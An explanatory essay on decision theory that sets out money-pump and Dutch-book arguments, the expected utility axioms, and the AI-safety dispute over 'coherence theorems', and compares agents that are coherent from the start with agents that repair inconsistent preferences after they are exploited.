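# Repairing inconsistent preferences as they are exploited, versus building agents that are coherent throughout

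## What are money pumps and Dutch books, and what are the two ways to guard against them?

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent making it, that leaves the agent certainly worse off by its own preferences. The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. No single trade or bet looks like a mistake, because the loss comes from the combination. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Both ideas belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Philosophers and economists use them to test whether a set of preferences or beliefs is consistent.

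There are two broad ways to protect an agent. Its designer can remove every conflict among its preferences and beliefs before it acts, or the agent can leave the conflicts in place and repair them when they start to cause losses.

### Preferences, utility and the four axioms

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines preference and indifference using a single relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent prefers A to B if A is at least as preferred as B but B is not at least as preferred as A. The agent is indifferent if each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a preferential gap if neither is. Someone with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange may still be unable to choose after the apple gets slightly better, whereas someone who was indifferent would then prefer the apple.

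Most choices have uncertain results, so expected utility theory treats them as lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it, and a lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a lottery with an even chance of an outcome with utility 10 and an outcome with utility 2 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. An agent that maximises expected utility will choose this lottery over a sure outcome with utility 5, but not over one with utility 7. Utility measures value to the agent, not money, so a cautious agent can assign much less utility to its second million than to its first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing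 theory of instrumental rationality, which is choosing suitable means to one's ends.

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit some utility function in this way exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
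- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is identical.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other lottery between them is worse than Y.

Gustafsson gives an everyday violation of each axiom. The apple and orange example violates completeness. Transitivity fails for a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and can't distinguish one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, and so is indifferent within each pair, but prefers three lumps to one. Independence fails for someone who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both. Continuity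 fails for someone who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the extra bar.

An agent is globally coherent when all of its preferences and probabilities jointly satisfy these axioms and the axioms of probability. Whether rationality requires global coherence is disputed. Gustafsson defends the axioms with money-pump arguments, while *There are no coherence theorems* objects that such arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

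### The three-option cycle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with A, and a trader offers it three swaps in turn.

| Trade | Preference behind it | What the agent then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up A for C | C over A | C | $1 |
| Gives up C for B | B over C | B | $2 |
| Gives up B for A | A over B | A | $3 |

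The agent has A again, as it did at the start, but has lost $3. If the agent doesn't change, the trader can repeat the same trades. Decision theorists call this a dominated choice because the agent could have kept both A and the $3, which is better in one respect that it cares about and worse in none.

Sensible reasons can lead to cyclic preferences like these. In Gustafsson's opening story, a newly hired academic in 1955 has three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. He prefers B to C because it carries more prestige for only a little less money, and A to B for the same reason. The dean, who has worked this out, charges him $20 for each change of contract and gives him back the original one after collecting $60. The preferences form a cycle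 because the academic lets rank decide whenever the difference in pay is small, but the two small differences add up to one large enough for pay to decide.

The argument depends on the agent paying to trade, so an agent might hope to escape by preferring C to A while refusing to pay anything for the exchange. Gustafsson answers that a real preference comes with some margin, perhaps a very small one, so there must be some price at which the agent would still trade. The payment can be money or anything else the agent would rather keep than lose.

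Paying to end up back where you started is not always a loss. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted a few days in Paris. She also imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for the morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. An observer who sees only the purchases cannot rule out that the program wanted that exact sequence. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and also to have money, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, then it has wasted the user's money by its own standards. Any method of catching money pumps therefore needs some information about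 what the agent wants, as well as a record of its transactions.

An agent with a utility function cannot fall into the cycle, because it pays only for swaps that increase its utility, and a series of such swaps can never return it to its starting point. To accept all three trades, it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

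### The 60/60 bet

The corresponding trap for beliefs needs a link between probabilities and prices. Hajek gives the usual one, in which someone who thinks a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will not. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it stays dry. The agent considers each ticket fair, since a 60% chance of gaining 40 cents balances a 40% chance of losing 60 cents. Together the tickets cost $1.20, but exactly one will pay out, so the agent gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

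The agent has broken one of the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, every probability is between 0 and 1, a certain truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible outcomes happens is the sum of their probabilities. It is certain that it will either rain or not rain, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the agent's add up to 120%. If it had given 40% to each, a bookmaker would instead have bought both tickets from it for 80 cents, and the agent would have had to pay out $1. Smaller errors lead to smaller losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, works through the same example with a degree of belief of .51 on each side, which gives a sure loss of 2 cents.

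The idea of a Dutch book goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 called degrees of belief "coherent" if no Dutch book can be made against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out two theorems that support the argument. The first is that if an agent's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. The second is the converse, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no such set exists, at least when the number of bets is finite. Without the converse, an agent would have little reason to become coherent, because a coherent agent might be just as easy to exploit.

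Both theorems are about exposure to loss, and an exposed agent does not always lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent with incoherent beliefs may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and that it can refuse to bet. A bookmaker could even take the other side of every bet and give the agent a sure gain. Global coherence removes the exposure, whereas an agent that repairs inconsistencies as they are exploited accepts some exposure and tries to keep its actual losses small.

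### The two designs, and those between them

In the globally coherent design, the designer finds and resolves every conflict in the agent's preferences and probabilities before the agent acts. For the three-option cycle, this means reversing one of the three preferences, which leaves a ranking of A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. For the 60/60 bet, it means picking two probabilities that add up to 100%. The agent then maximises expected utility. It still learns from evidence, but it does not have to watch for exploitation.

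Such an agent can leave most comparisons unmade until it needs them. Gustafsson likens completeness to a pocket calculator, which uses a small procedure to work out each sum on demand instead of storing a list of every sum. The designer has to specify a procedure that gives consistent answers.

Reactive repair (a descriptive label, not an established term) leaves the conflicts where they are. The agent detects exploitation, or an imminent case of it, and changes only the preferences or beliefs involved. In its plainest form it waits for the loss:

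1. The agent acts on its preferences and probabilities as they stand, and keeps a record of its trades and bets.
2. It searches the record for losses that bought it nothing.
3. When it finds one, it traces the loss to the preferences or beliefs that produced it.
4. It changes one of those, leaves everything else alone, and carries on.

In the three-option cycle, this agent would go round once, notice that it holds A again with $3 less, and reverse one of its preferences, such as the one behind the last swap. It would then prefer B to A, and its ranking would be B, C, A, without a cycle. This rule is crude, and how an agent should recognise a loss and choose which preference to give up is a separate problem. The standard money-pump argument does not allow the agent to revise its preferences in this way. In Gustafsson's decision problems, they stay fixed from the first offer to the last.

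In an essay on advanced AI, Grace lists three ways consistency can arise: an agent reforms its own preferences, the process that produces the agent favours consistent preferences, or consistent agents outcompete inconsistent ones. Reactive repair relies on the first and the globally coherent design on the second. Competition can act on both kinds of agent.

One design between these extremes lets the agent keep its conflicting preferences but has it check every offer against its record before accepting. How much money this saves depends on the test. If the agent refuses only trades that would return it to something it has already held, with less money, it will refuse the third swap in the cycle. It will then be left with B and $2 poorer, although it still prefers the A it started with. If it instead refuses any trade that would leave it with something it likes less than one of its earlier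 positions, it will refuse the second swap, because it prefers A with all its money to B with $2 less. It will stop at C, having paid $1 for an exchange it wanted. A similar check works on the 60/60 bet. After paying 60 cents for the rain ticket, the agent can see that buying the dry ticket for another 60 cents would mean paying $1.20 for a certain $1.

Another intermediate design is the periodic audit. At set intervals, the agent searches some part of its preferences and probabilities for conflicts and resolves any it finds, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The agent is unprotected between audits. If it audits itself after every 30 swaps, a trader who has found the three-option cycle can take $30 from it before the next audit. An audit that covered everything and came before the first trade would be the globally coherent design.

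| Design | When the agent or its designer looks for conflicts | What changes | Paid in the three-option cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globally coherent | Before the first trade | Every conflict | Nothing, except for swaps that improve its position |
| Periodic audit | At set intervals | Conflicts in the part searched | $1 for every swap since the last audit |
| Check before each trade | At every offer | The agent refuses the trade or repairs the conflict behind it | $1 or $2, depending on the test |
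| Reactive, plainest form | After a loss | Only the part that failed | $3 |

### What to compare

The last column of the table measures only losses before repair, and the reactive agent does well there because the sums are small. Its first loss could be much larger. If the tickets in the 60/60 bet paid $100,000 instead of $1, the agent would lose $20,000 before making any repair. It may also have no chance to react in time. The cycle takes three separate trades, which gives the agent some chance to notice the problem, but a bookmaker can sell both tickets at the same moment, and an agent that learns only from completed losses will get no warning.

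Repairing preferences as they are exploited seems at first to take less computation than making them coherent throughout. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs, not counting lotteries among them, and an agent may face only a few dozen of those choices. The reactive agent spends no effort on conflicts that never come up. However, it needs memory to store its past trades and time to search them, and an agent that checks each trade beforehand spends computation on harmless offers as well as dangerous ones.

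A coherent agent can still be inaccurate. An agent that gives rain a 99% chance and dry weather 1% is coherent. If it rains one day in ten, that agent will lose steadily to anyone who bets on dry weather, though no set of bets makes its loss certain in advance. Coherence can even conflict with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an agent who must give odds on a statement that is a truth of logic, when she has no idea whether it is. Any figure below 100% exposes her to a sure loss, yet 50% seems more reasonable than a certainty she has no grounds for. So a repair that restores coherence may leave the agent's beliefs no more accurate, and may even make them less accurate.

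The designs also differ in which values the agent ends up with, which the dollar figures don't measure. All three ways of breaking the cycle stop the pump equally well. As Grace observes, where a creature ends up depends on what mechanisms detect its problems and how it resolves them. For example, under the crude rule of reversing the preference behind the last swap, an agent that starts with A goes round the cycle, reverses its preference for A over B, and from then on ranks A last. An identical agent that starts with B makes its last swap from C to B, so it reverses its preference for B over C and ranks B last. Each agent has lost $3 and no longer has a cycle, but they now disagree about whether A is better than B, only because they started with different items. A designer who settles the cycle in advance also has to pick one of the three rankings, and the cycle itself gives no reason to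 prefer any of them.

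## Do money-pump arguments show that a rational agent must be fully coherent?

Money-pump arguments make a strong case against cyclic preferences and a fairly strong one for the independence axiom, but they do not establish every axiom of expected utility theory. The corresponding arguments about beliefs depend on a premise about combining bets that several philosophers reject.

Frank Ramsey started this line of argument in a 1926 essay. In the passage Hájek quotes, Ramsey mainly complains that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will choose differently depending on how the options are put to them. He presents their losses to a cunning bettor only as a consequence of this. The first money pump, about a dean and three contracts, appeared in a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson doubts that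 they meant it as an argument about exploitation. They may only have wanted to show that someone with cyclic preferences would regret any choice among the three contracts.

De Finetti's theorem, that betting prices which break the axioms of probability allow a Dutch book, can be proved one axiom at a time. Suppose every ticket pays $1 if it wins. An agent that puts a negative price on a ticket will pay someone to take it, although the ticket can never cost its holder anything. An agent that prices a certainty at 90 cents will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1. An agent breaks the addition rule if it prices a ticket on team X winning a tournament at 30 cents, a ticket on team Y at 20 cents, and a ticket on "X or Y" at 60 cents. A bookmaker can buy the first two from the agent for 50 cents and sell it the third for 60. The agent then loses 10 cents whoever wins, because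 the payouts cancel.

The converse theorem says that prices which obey the probability axioms allow no Dutch book. If the prices are probabilities, each bet has an expected value of zero by those probabilities, and so does any finite set of bets. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists. Hájek points out that the Dutch book argument needs this converse, because the risk of exploitation is no reason to obey the axioms if agents who obey them can be exploited too.

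### How foresight defeats the simple cycle

A sure loss is a sign of irrationality only if the agent knew what was coming, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader. So a money-pump argument has to assume that the agent knows every offer in advance and can reason back from the last one, a method called backward induction.

Suppose the agent in the three-option cycle is offered swaps from A to C, C to B and B to A at $1 each, and the trader stops as soon as it refuses one. At the third offer, the agent would hold B and would pay to get A back. It knows this when it considers the second offer, so it compares ending up with A and $3 poorer if it accepts with keeping C and being $1 poorer if it refuses. It prefers C, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C for $1, which it prefers to keeping A. The agent makes one swap that it wanted and stops.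 Edward McClennen made this argument in 1990, and *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz, 2014) gives a corrected version.

### Pumps that work on agents with foresight

Rabinowicz had found a way round this defence in 2000. His trader is persistent and repeats any refused offer at the next stage, for three stages in all. The agent's final position depends only on how many swaps it accepts. With none it keeps A, with one it has C and has paid $1, with two it has B and has paid $2, and with three it is back at A and has paid $3. The table lists the stages from last to first, and each row takes the agent's later choices from the rows above.

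| Stage | Swaps accepted so far | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | None | C, paid $1 | A, paid nothing | Accept |
| Third | One | B, paid $2 | C, paid $1 | Accept |
| Third | Two | A, paid $3 | B, paid $2 | Accept |
| Second | None | B, paid $2 | C, paid $1 | Accept |
| Second | One | A, paid $3 | B, paid $2 | Accept |
| First | None | A, paid $3 | B, paid $2 | Accept |

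The agent sees the whole scheme in advance and still loses $3. Refusing the first offer doesn't help, because the agent knows it would then accept the next two and end up with B, and it prefers A to B even though A costs a dollar more. Rabinowicz proved that the result holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, provided the payments never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

Critics reasonably object that some rows of the table describe positions the agent could reach only by making a mistake, such as the row in which it has refused the first offer. An agent that had just chosen irrationally might no longer trust itself to choose rationally, and in that case the calculation for the first stage no longer holds.

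In 2020 Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a pump that avoids the problem by moving the payment to the front. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls it the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the game:

1. The trader offers to let the agent keep A for a small fee.
2. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B in exchange for A, free of charge.
3. If it refuses again, the trader offers C in exchange for A, also free.

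The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so the agent would accept that offer and take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, and the agent prefers A minus the fee to B, so it accepts the first offer. It pays a fee for A, which it already had and could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

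Here the agent needs to trust itself only at points it can reach without having made a mistake. Suppose it could rationally reach all three offers. At the second offer, it would expect to take C at the third. Since it prefers B to C, refusing B would be irrational, which is a contradiction. Now suppose it could rationally reach only the first two offers. It would expect to take B at the second, so refusing to pay the fee at the first would be irrational, which is again a contradiction. Paying the fee is therefore the only rational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extended the series so that the agent pays more than $1 million to keep A. That version requires only that an extra penny on every option would not change the agent's preferences.

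The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that these schemes take the agent's money but denies that they reveal any irrationality. He argues that at the first offer the agent cannot choose to refuse every offer, because it can only predict what it will do later. It therefore never picks an option that is worse than another available at the time. Levi compares the losses to a tax on having certain preferences, and sees no general duty to change one's preferences to avoid a tax. Rabinowicz replies with a slightly different case, in which the agent could settle the whole series in one decision but instead decides on each offer as it comes. A better option is then available to the agent from the start, as in an ordinary Dutch book.

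Rabinowicz draws a conditional conclusion from this: an agent that takes its decisions one at a time had better have preferences without cycles, while an agent that can decide on everything together doesn't need that protection. Deciding together is fairly easy when all the offers arrive at once. It is much harder when they are spread over months, since an agent can't always bind its later self. (Whether an agent could simply commit itself to a plan and stick to it is the subject of the next section.)

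An agent can also escape by changing its preferences once the trouble becomes clear, as reactive repair does. Gustafsson doesn't object to this, but he says that if an agent must give up its cyclic preferences to stop the losses, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. He seems right about the preferences, but his point doesn't settle when the agent should give them up, which is the only difference between the two designs.

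### The pump for independence, and the near miss for continuity

Most real violations of expected utility theory involve risk rather than cyclic preferences. The agent in the earlier example prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but reverses this preference once both options carry an added one-in-three chance of nothing. Gustafsson's pump for independence works on this agent as follows.

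The agent holds a two-stage ticket. The agent has a two-in-three chance of passing the first stage, and if it passes, a fair coin decides whether it gets $3 million or nothing, so its overall chance of getting $3 million is one in three. Before the first stage, a trader offers to make the ticket final, so that it can't be exchanged later, for a fee of, say, $100. If the agent refuses and then passes the first stage, the trader will offer to replace the coin toss with a sure $1 million.

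Reasoning backwards, the agent knows it would accept that second offer, because it prefers the sure million to the toss. So if it refuses to pay the fee, it will end up with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after paying the $100 fee, so it pays. But it could have had the same ticket for free by refusing both offers, and compared with doing that, it is $100 worse off however the draws come out.

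A similar pump exploits the best-known challenge to independence, a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million (L1) to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (L2). The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (L4) to an 11% chance of $1 million (L3). Suppose such a person holds a gamble in which a fair coin decides between L2 and L3. After the toss, a trader will offer to replace L2 with L1, or L3 with L4, for $2. The person would accept either swap, so the gamble becomes a toss-up between L1 and L4, less $2. But before the toss, both gambles give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The person can see that the later swap will cost $2 without improving these chances, so if the trader offers before the toss to cancel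 it for $1, they pay. They end up $1 poorer than if they had refused every trade.

Both pumps are quite persuasive, because neither relies on the agent making a mistake about the odds. However, the first rules out only reversals, in which the agent prefers one lottery to another but prefers the second once the same extra chance is mixed into both. To get the full axiom that expected utility theory needs, Gustafsson must also exclude an agent that becomes indifferent after the mixing, and to do so he assumes completeness and transitivity. His argument for transitivity also assumes completeness. Both arguments therefore depend on the pump for completeness, in which the agent's preferences permit the losing trades but don't force it to make them.

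Gustafsson's argument for continuity does not use a true money pump. Suppose the person from the candy-bar example, who won't accept any risk of sudden death for a second bar, has two bars and a one-in-a-trillion risk of dying. They will pay a fixed sum to remove the risk, and would pay the same sum if the risk were a million times smaller. A trader can therefore collect the money while giving up almost nothing, which Gustafsson regards as arbitrarily close to pure exploitation. But the person gets a slightly smaller chance of death for the money, so the loss is not certain.

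A better money pump won't close this gap. Gustafsson himself cites a rule called stochastic leximin, which gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes. The rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. It never leads to a sure loss, so an agent that wanted only to avoid sure losses could follow it. Expected utility theory requires preferences that can be represented by a single utility number for each outcome. This agent's preferences can't be, though they could be represented by an ordered list of numbers in which later entries only break ties. The agent would not be an especially easy target either. A swindler who offered to remove a tiny risk of disaster for $100 would have to persuade the agent that no other use of the $100 would reduce the risk more.

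### Dutch books over time

A bookmaker can also spread bets over time, which produces arguments about how beliefs should change. The usual rule is conditionalisation, which says that an agent who becomes certain of some evidence should give each claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that the evidence was true. Ordinary Dutch books don't support this rule. As *Dutch book arguments and consistency* notes, Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that an agent can update in some other way and still be safe from every set of bets at its new prices, provided those prices obey the axioms. David Lewis showed that if an agent follows any other updating policy, a bookmaker who places some bets before the evidence arrives and others afterwards can guarantee it a loss. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who conditionalises and whose prices obey the axioms cannot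 be exploited this way. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that these theorems need substantial assumptions about what evidence the agent might receive.

Bas van Fraassen used the same method in 1984 to defend a more surprising principle, called Reflection. An agent that satisfies it defers to its own future opinion: on the supposition that it will rate a claim at 50% tomorrow, it rates the claim at 50% today. Rabinowicz takes an example from David Christensen to show how a violation costs money. An agent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that by tomorrow it will rate some claim at 50% or less. It also thinks that this rating would be too low, and that in that case the claim would really be 75% likely. A bookmaker sells it two tickets today:

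- For $1, a ticket that pays $5 if tomorrow's rating is 50% or less.
- For $15, a ticket that pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if tomorrow's rating is above 50%.

Both prices are fair by the agent's current probabilities. If tomorrow's rating is 50% or less, the bookmaker buys back a $20 ticket on the claim for $10, a price the agent will then consider fair or better.

| | Rating above 50% | Rating 50% or less |
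|---|---|---|
| First ticket | Loses $1 | Gains $4 |
| Second ticket | Refunded | Bought for $15, sold back for $10 |
| Total | Loses $1 | Loses $1 |

An agent with foresight might refuse today's bets to prevent tomorrow's. Skyrms answered this objection by imagining a persistent bookmaker, the model for the persistent trader in Rabinowicz's pump. This bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever happens today, and adds a small bonus, say 10 cents, for every bet the agent accepts. Refusing today's bets would not prevent tomorrow's and would lose the agent the bonuses, so the agent accepts, and loses 70 or 80 cents.

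Violating Reflection is often sensible. Someone who expects to be drunk tonight should not defer now to what they will think then about their driving. If the argument condemns this person, the argument is flawed. Christensen points out that a husband and wife with different opinions can also jointly lose money for certain. If one gives rain a 30% chance and the other 40%, a bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on rain from the first for 30 cents and sell one to the second for 40. Nobody concludes that either spouse is irrational, and Christensen sees no more irrationality in one person disagreeing with their earlier self. This supports the case for an agent that repairs its beliefs as it goes, since its opinions before and after a repair will differ, though the agent must still guard against traders who remember its old prices.

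### Are bets that are fair one by one fair together?

Every Dutch book with more than one bet relies on what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values. Frederic Schick challenged this principle in 1986, arguing that an agent can without contradiction consider each bet fair but decline the whole set after noticing that it guarantees a loss. The value of several things together often differs from the sum of their separate values. For example, two small prizes may each be useless to someone who needs a bus fare but valuable together if they cover it. Placing one bet can also affect another. Hájek imagines being confident both that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, when she hates him betting on politics. Betting on Labour could then make him lose a bet on her mood.

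Skyrms and Brad Armendt defend Dutch books by returning to Ramsey's original complaint. On their view, the money only illustrates the underlying fault of putting two different values on the same thing. In the 60/60 bet, the agent values a guaranteed dollar at $1 when it is seen as a dollar, and at $1.20 when it is seen as a rain ticket plus a dry ticket. That does look like a fault when the sums are small and the bets don't affect each other, as here. But Skyrms and Armendt assume that the agent ought to value the pair of tickets at $1.20, which someone who rejects the package principle denies. Hájek also notes that supporters can't restrict the argument to bets that don't interact, because an agent's only violations might involve bets that do.

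The principle is much less plausible when there are infinitely many bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but she will lose her place in the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off eating any given piece than leaving it. But if she eats every piece for that reason, she will be expelled, which is far worse for her than going without the apple.

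Hájek raised another difficulty in 2005. A bookmaker who takes the other side of the 60/60 bet gives the agent a sure gain of 20 cents, which Hájek called a "good book". If a possible sure loss is a reason to become coherent, a possible sure gain seems to be a reason not to. The best answer is that a coherent agent can collect sure gains too, because it will accept bets that are better than fair. If it gives rain a 50% chance and someone offers it both tickets at 40 cents each, it will buy them and make 20 cents. Only the incoherent agent is also open to sure losses. This answer repairs the argument, but it does not support the package principle.

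### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Some writers on AI safety have gone further, claiming that it is mathematically necessary for an agent that doesn't waste resources to follow expected utility theory. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* introduces the idea with an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will spend a lot of money on taxis. The example suggests a general theorem that an agent must be making dominated choices if no consistent ordering fits its behaviour. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes coherence theorems as a family of results, each saying that an agent that isn't "shooting itself in the foot" in a particular sense must have a particular kind of consistency.

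In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that none of the theorems people cite proves the required claim. Most of them give conditions under which an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, and have nothing to do with exploitation.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Connection with losses |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Which preferences over lotteries fit a utility function | None |
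| Savage | The same, with the agent's probabilities worked out from its preferences | None |
| Cox | When degrees of belief behave like probabilities | None |
| Dutch book | Which degrees of belief allow a sure loss | Direct, but puts no limits on preferences |
| Complete class | Which policies no other policy dominates | Direct, but assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a rational agent must be fully coherent. Under the theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability assignment that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. But its assumptions exclude agents with preferential gaps, so it can't be used to show that such agents will lose anything.

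Commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that his title was bound to be true. One said he could have used the same method to claim that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Another proved a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, that it would pay to move from any situation to any other. If no round trip ever costs it money overall, then whenever it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to go from Z back to X. Otherwise, the trip from X to Y to Z and back to X would be a money pump.

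Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. He answered that the broader definition doesn't help the argument from coherence, because however one fills in Yudkowsky's formula, either no such theorem exists or the theorem doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. The two sides ended up quite close on the mathematics. They still disagree about whether earlier writers had overlooked the assumption of completeness or merely left it out when they put the theorems into plain English. Thornley has the stronger case on the substantive point, since completeness is the assumption a sceptic would question.

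Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, took a more constructive approach and set out the simplest case they could. The world moves through a series of states, the agent's action fixes the next state with certainty, and only the final state matters. Even here, some behaviour is optimal only if nothing the agent does matters. Suppose the agent can reach every state from every other but always stays where it starts. For this to be optimal, X must be at least as good as Y when it starts in X, and Y at least as good as X when it starts in Y. The same goes for every pair, so all the states must be equally good.

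This result depends on the assumption that only the final state counts. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* objected that the theorem assumes the agent has values over outcomes, and that without a restriction like this almost anything is "representable as a utility-maximiser".

### Redescribing the outcomes

The commenter's second objection also applies outside the toy case. Like Grace's traveller to Paris, Omohundro's taxi passenger may have wanted the whole round trip. If that exact journey has a utility of 1 and every other journey has a utility of 0, the passenger has maximised utility. A utility function like this can be constructed for any behaviour, provided the description of an outcome can include how the agent got there.

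A defender of cyclic preferences can use this to escape the Upfront Money Pump. The agent prefers A minus the fee to B, but it may prefer B to "A minus the fee, when I could have kept A for nothing". It then refuses to pay, without going against any of its preferences. Gustafsson answers that if there is no limit on such descriptions, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. He therefore proposes that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that it is irrational to care about the mere fact that one could have kept A, since the description of what one ends up with already includes every difference that matters.

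That limit makes the money-pump arguments work again, but only with a premise about what it is rational to care about, and no theorem establishes that premise. It is easy to accept for money. It is less obvious for someone who resents being cheated and would give up a little to avoid it, because they care partly about how they reached an outcome.

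## Can an agent with inconsistent preferences simply refuse the trades that would exploit it?

It can, but if its preferences are cyclic, it must sometimes turn down an option it prefers. An agent whose only fault is a preferential gap, like the one between the apple and the orange, never has to do this, though it does need a record of what it has turned down. To collect every available gain, it must also know which offers are coming.

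### Declining the last trade

The simplest suggestion, made by Frederic Schick in 1986, is that someone who has made a couple of losing trades may "get the drift" and refuse any more (as reported in Levy 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*). In the three-option cycle, the agent would stop at B after losing $2.

Refusing one trade achieves less against the Upfront Money Pump, which offers A for a small fee, then B for free, then C for free. An agent that refuses only to pay the fee will then take B, which it likes less than A minus the fee. To keep A without paying, it must also refuse B and C, even though it prefers C to A.

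Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the problem with cyclic preferences doesn't depend on trades. Suppose someone with such preferences makes a single choice from A, B and C. There is no trade to refuse, but whichever option they take, they would rather have had another. Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would seem cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome, which seems cultured rather than cowardly.

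Levy concludes that neither version of the pump shows what is wrong with cyclic preferences, but he doesn't claim that refusing to trade cures them. David Lewis made a similar point about Dutch books, that refusing to deal with a crooked bookmaker doesn't remove the contradiction in your opinions. This limitation matters a lot if the question is whether the agent is rational, but less to a designer who only wants to prevent losses.

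### Keeping to a plan

Refusing all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump requires what Edward McClennen called resolute choice in 1990. The agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when a later step goes against its preference at that moment. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts of how this might work and rejects them all.

| Version | What happens once the agent adopts the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
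|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers to deviate | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | It comes to prefer every step of the plan | If it has to change its preferences, they were faulty |
| Constraint | It loses the ability to deviate | Agents can still break their plans |
| Second-order | It gains a higher-level preference for steadfastness | Its ordinary preferences should already include everything it cares about |
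| Fine-grained | It values sticking to the plan for its own sake | Having once made a plan is no reason to follow it |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This doesn't stop the Upfront Money Pump, and deviating isn't irrational |

Gustafsson also objects that the revision and constraint versions give the agent an extra option at the start, to change its preferences or bind itself. A decision problem could penalize this option so heavily that the agent wouldn't take it, and the original pump would then work. This is a fair reply to someone defending cyclic preferences, because the money-pump argument needs only one possible situation in which the agent loses. It is less worrying for a designer, since an ordinary trader can't penalize an agent for doing either.

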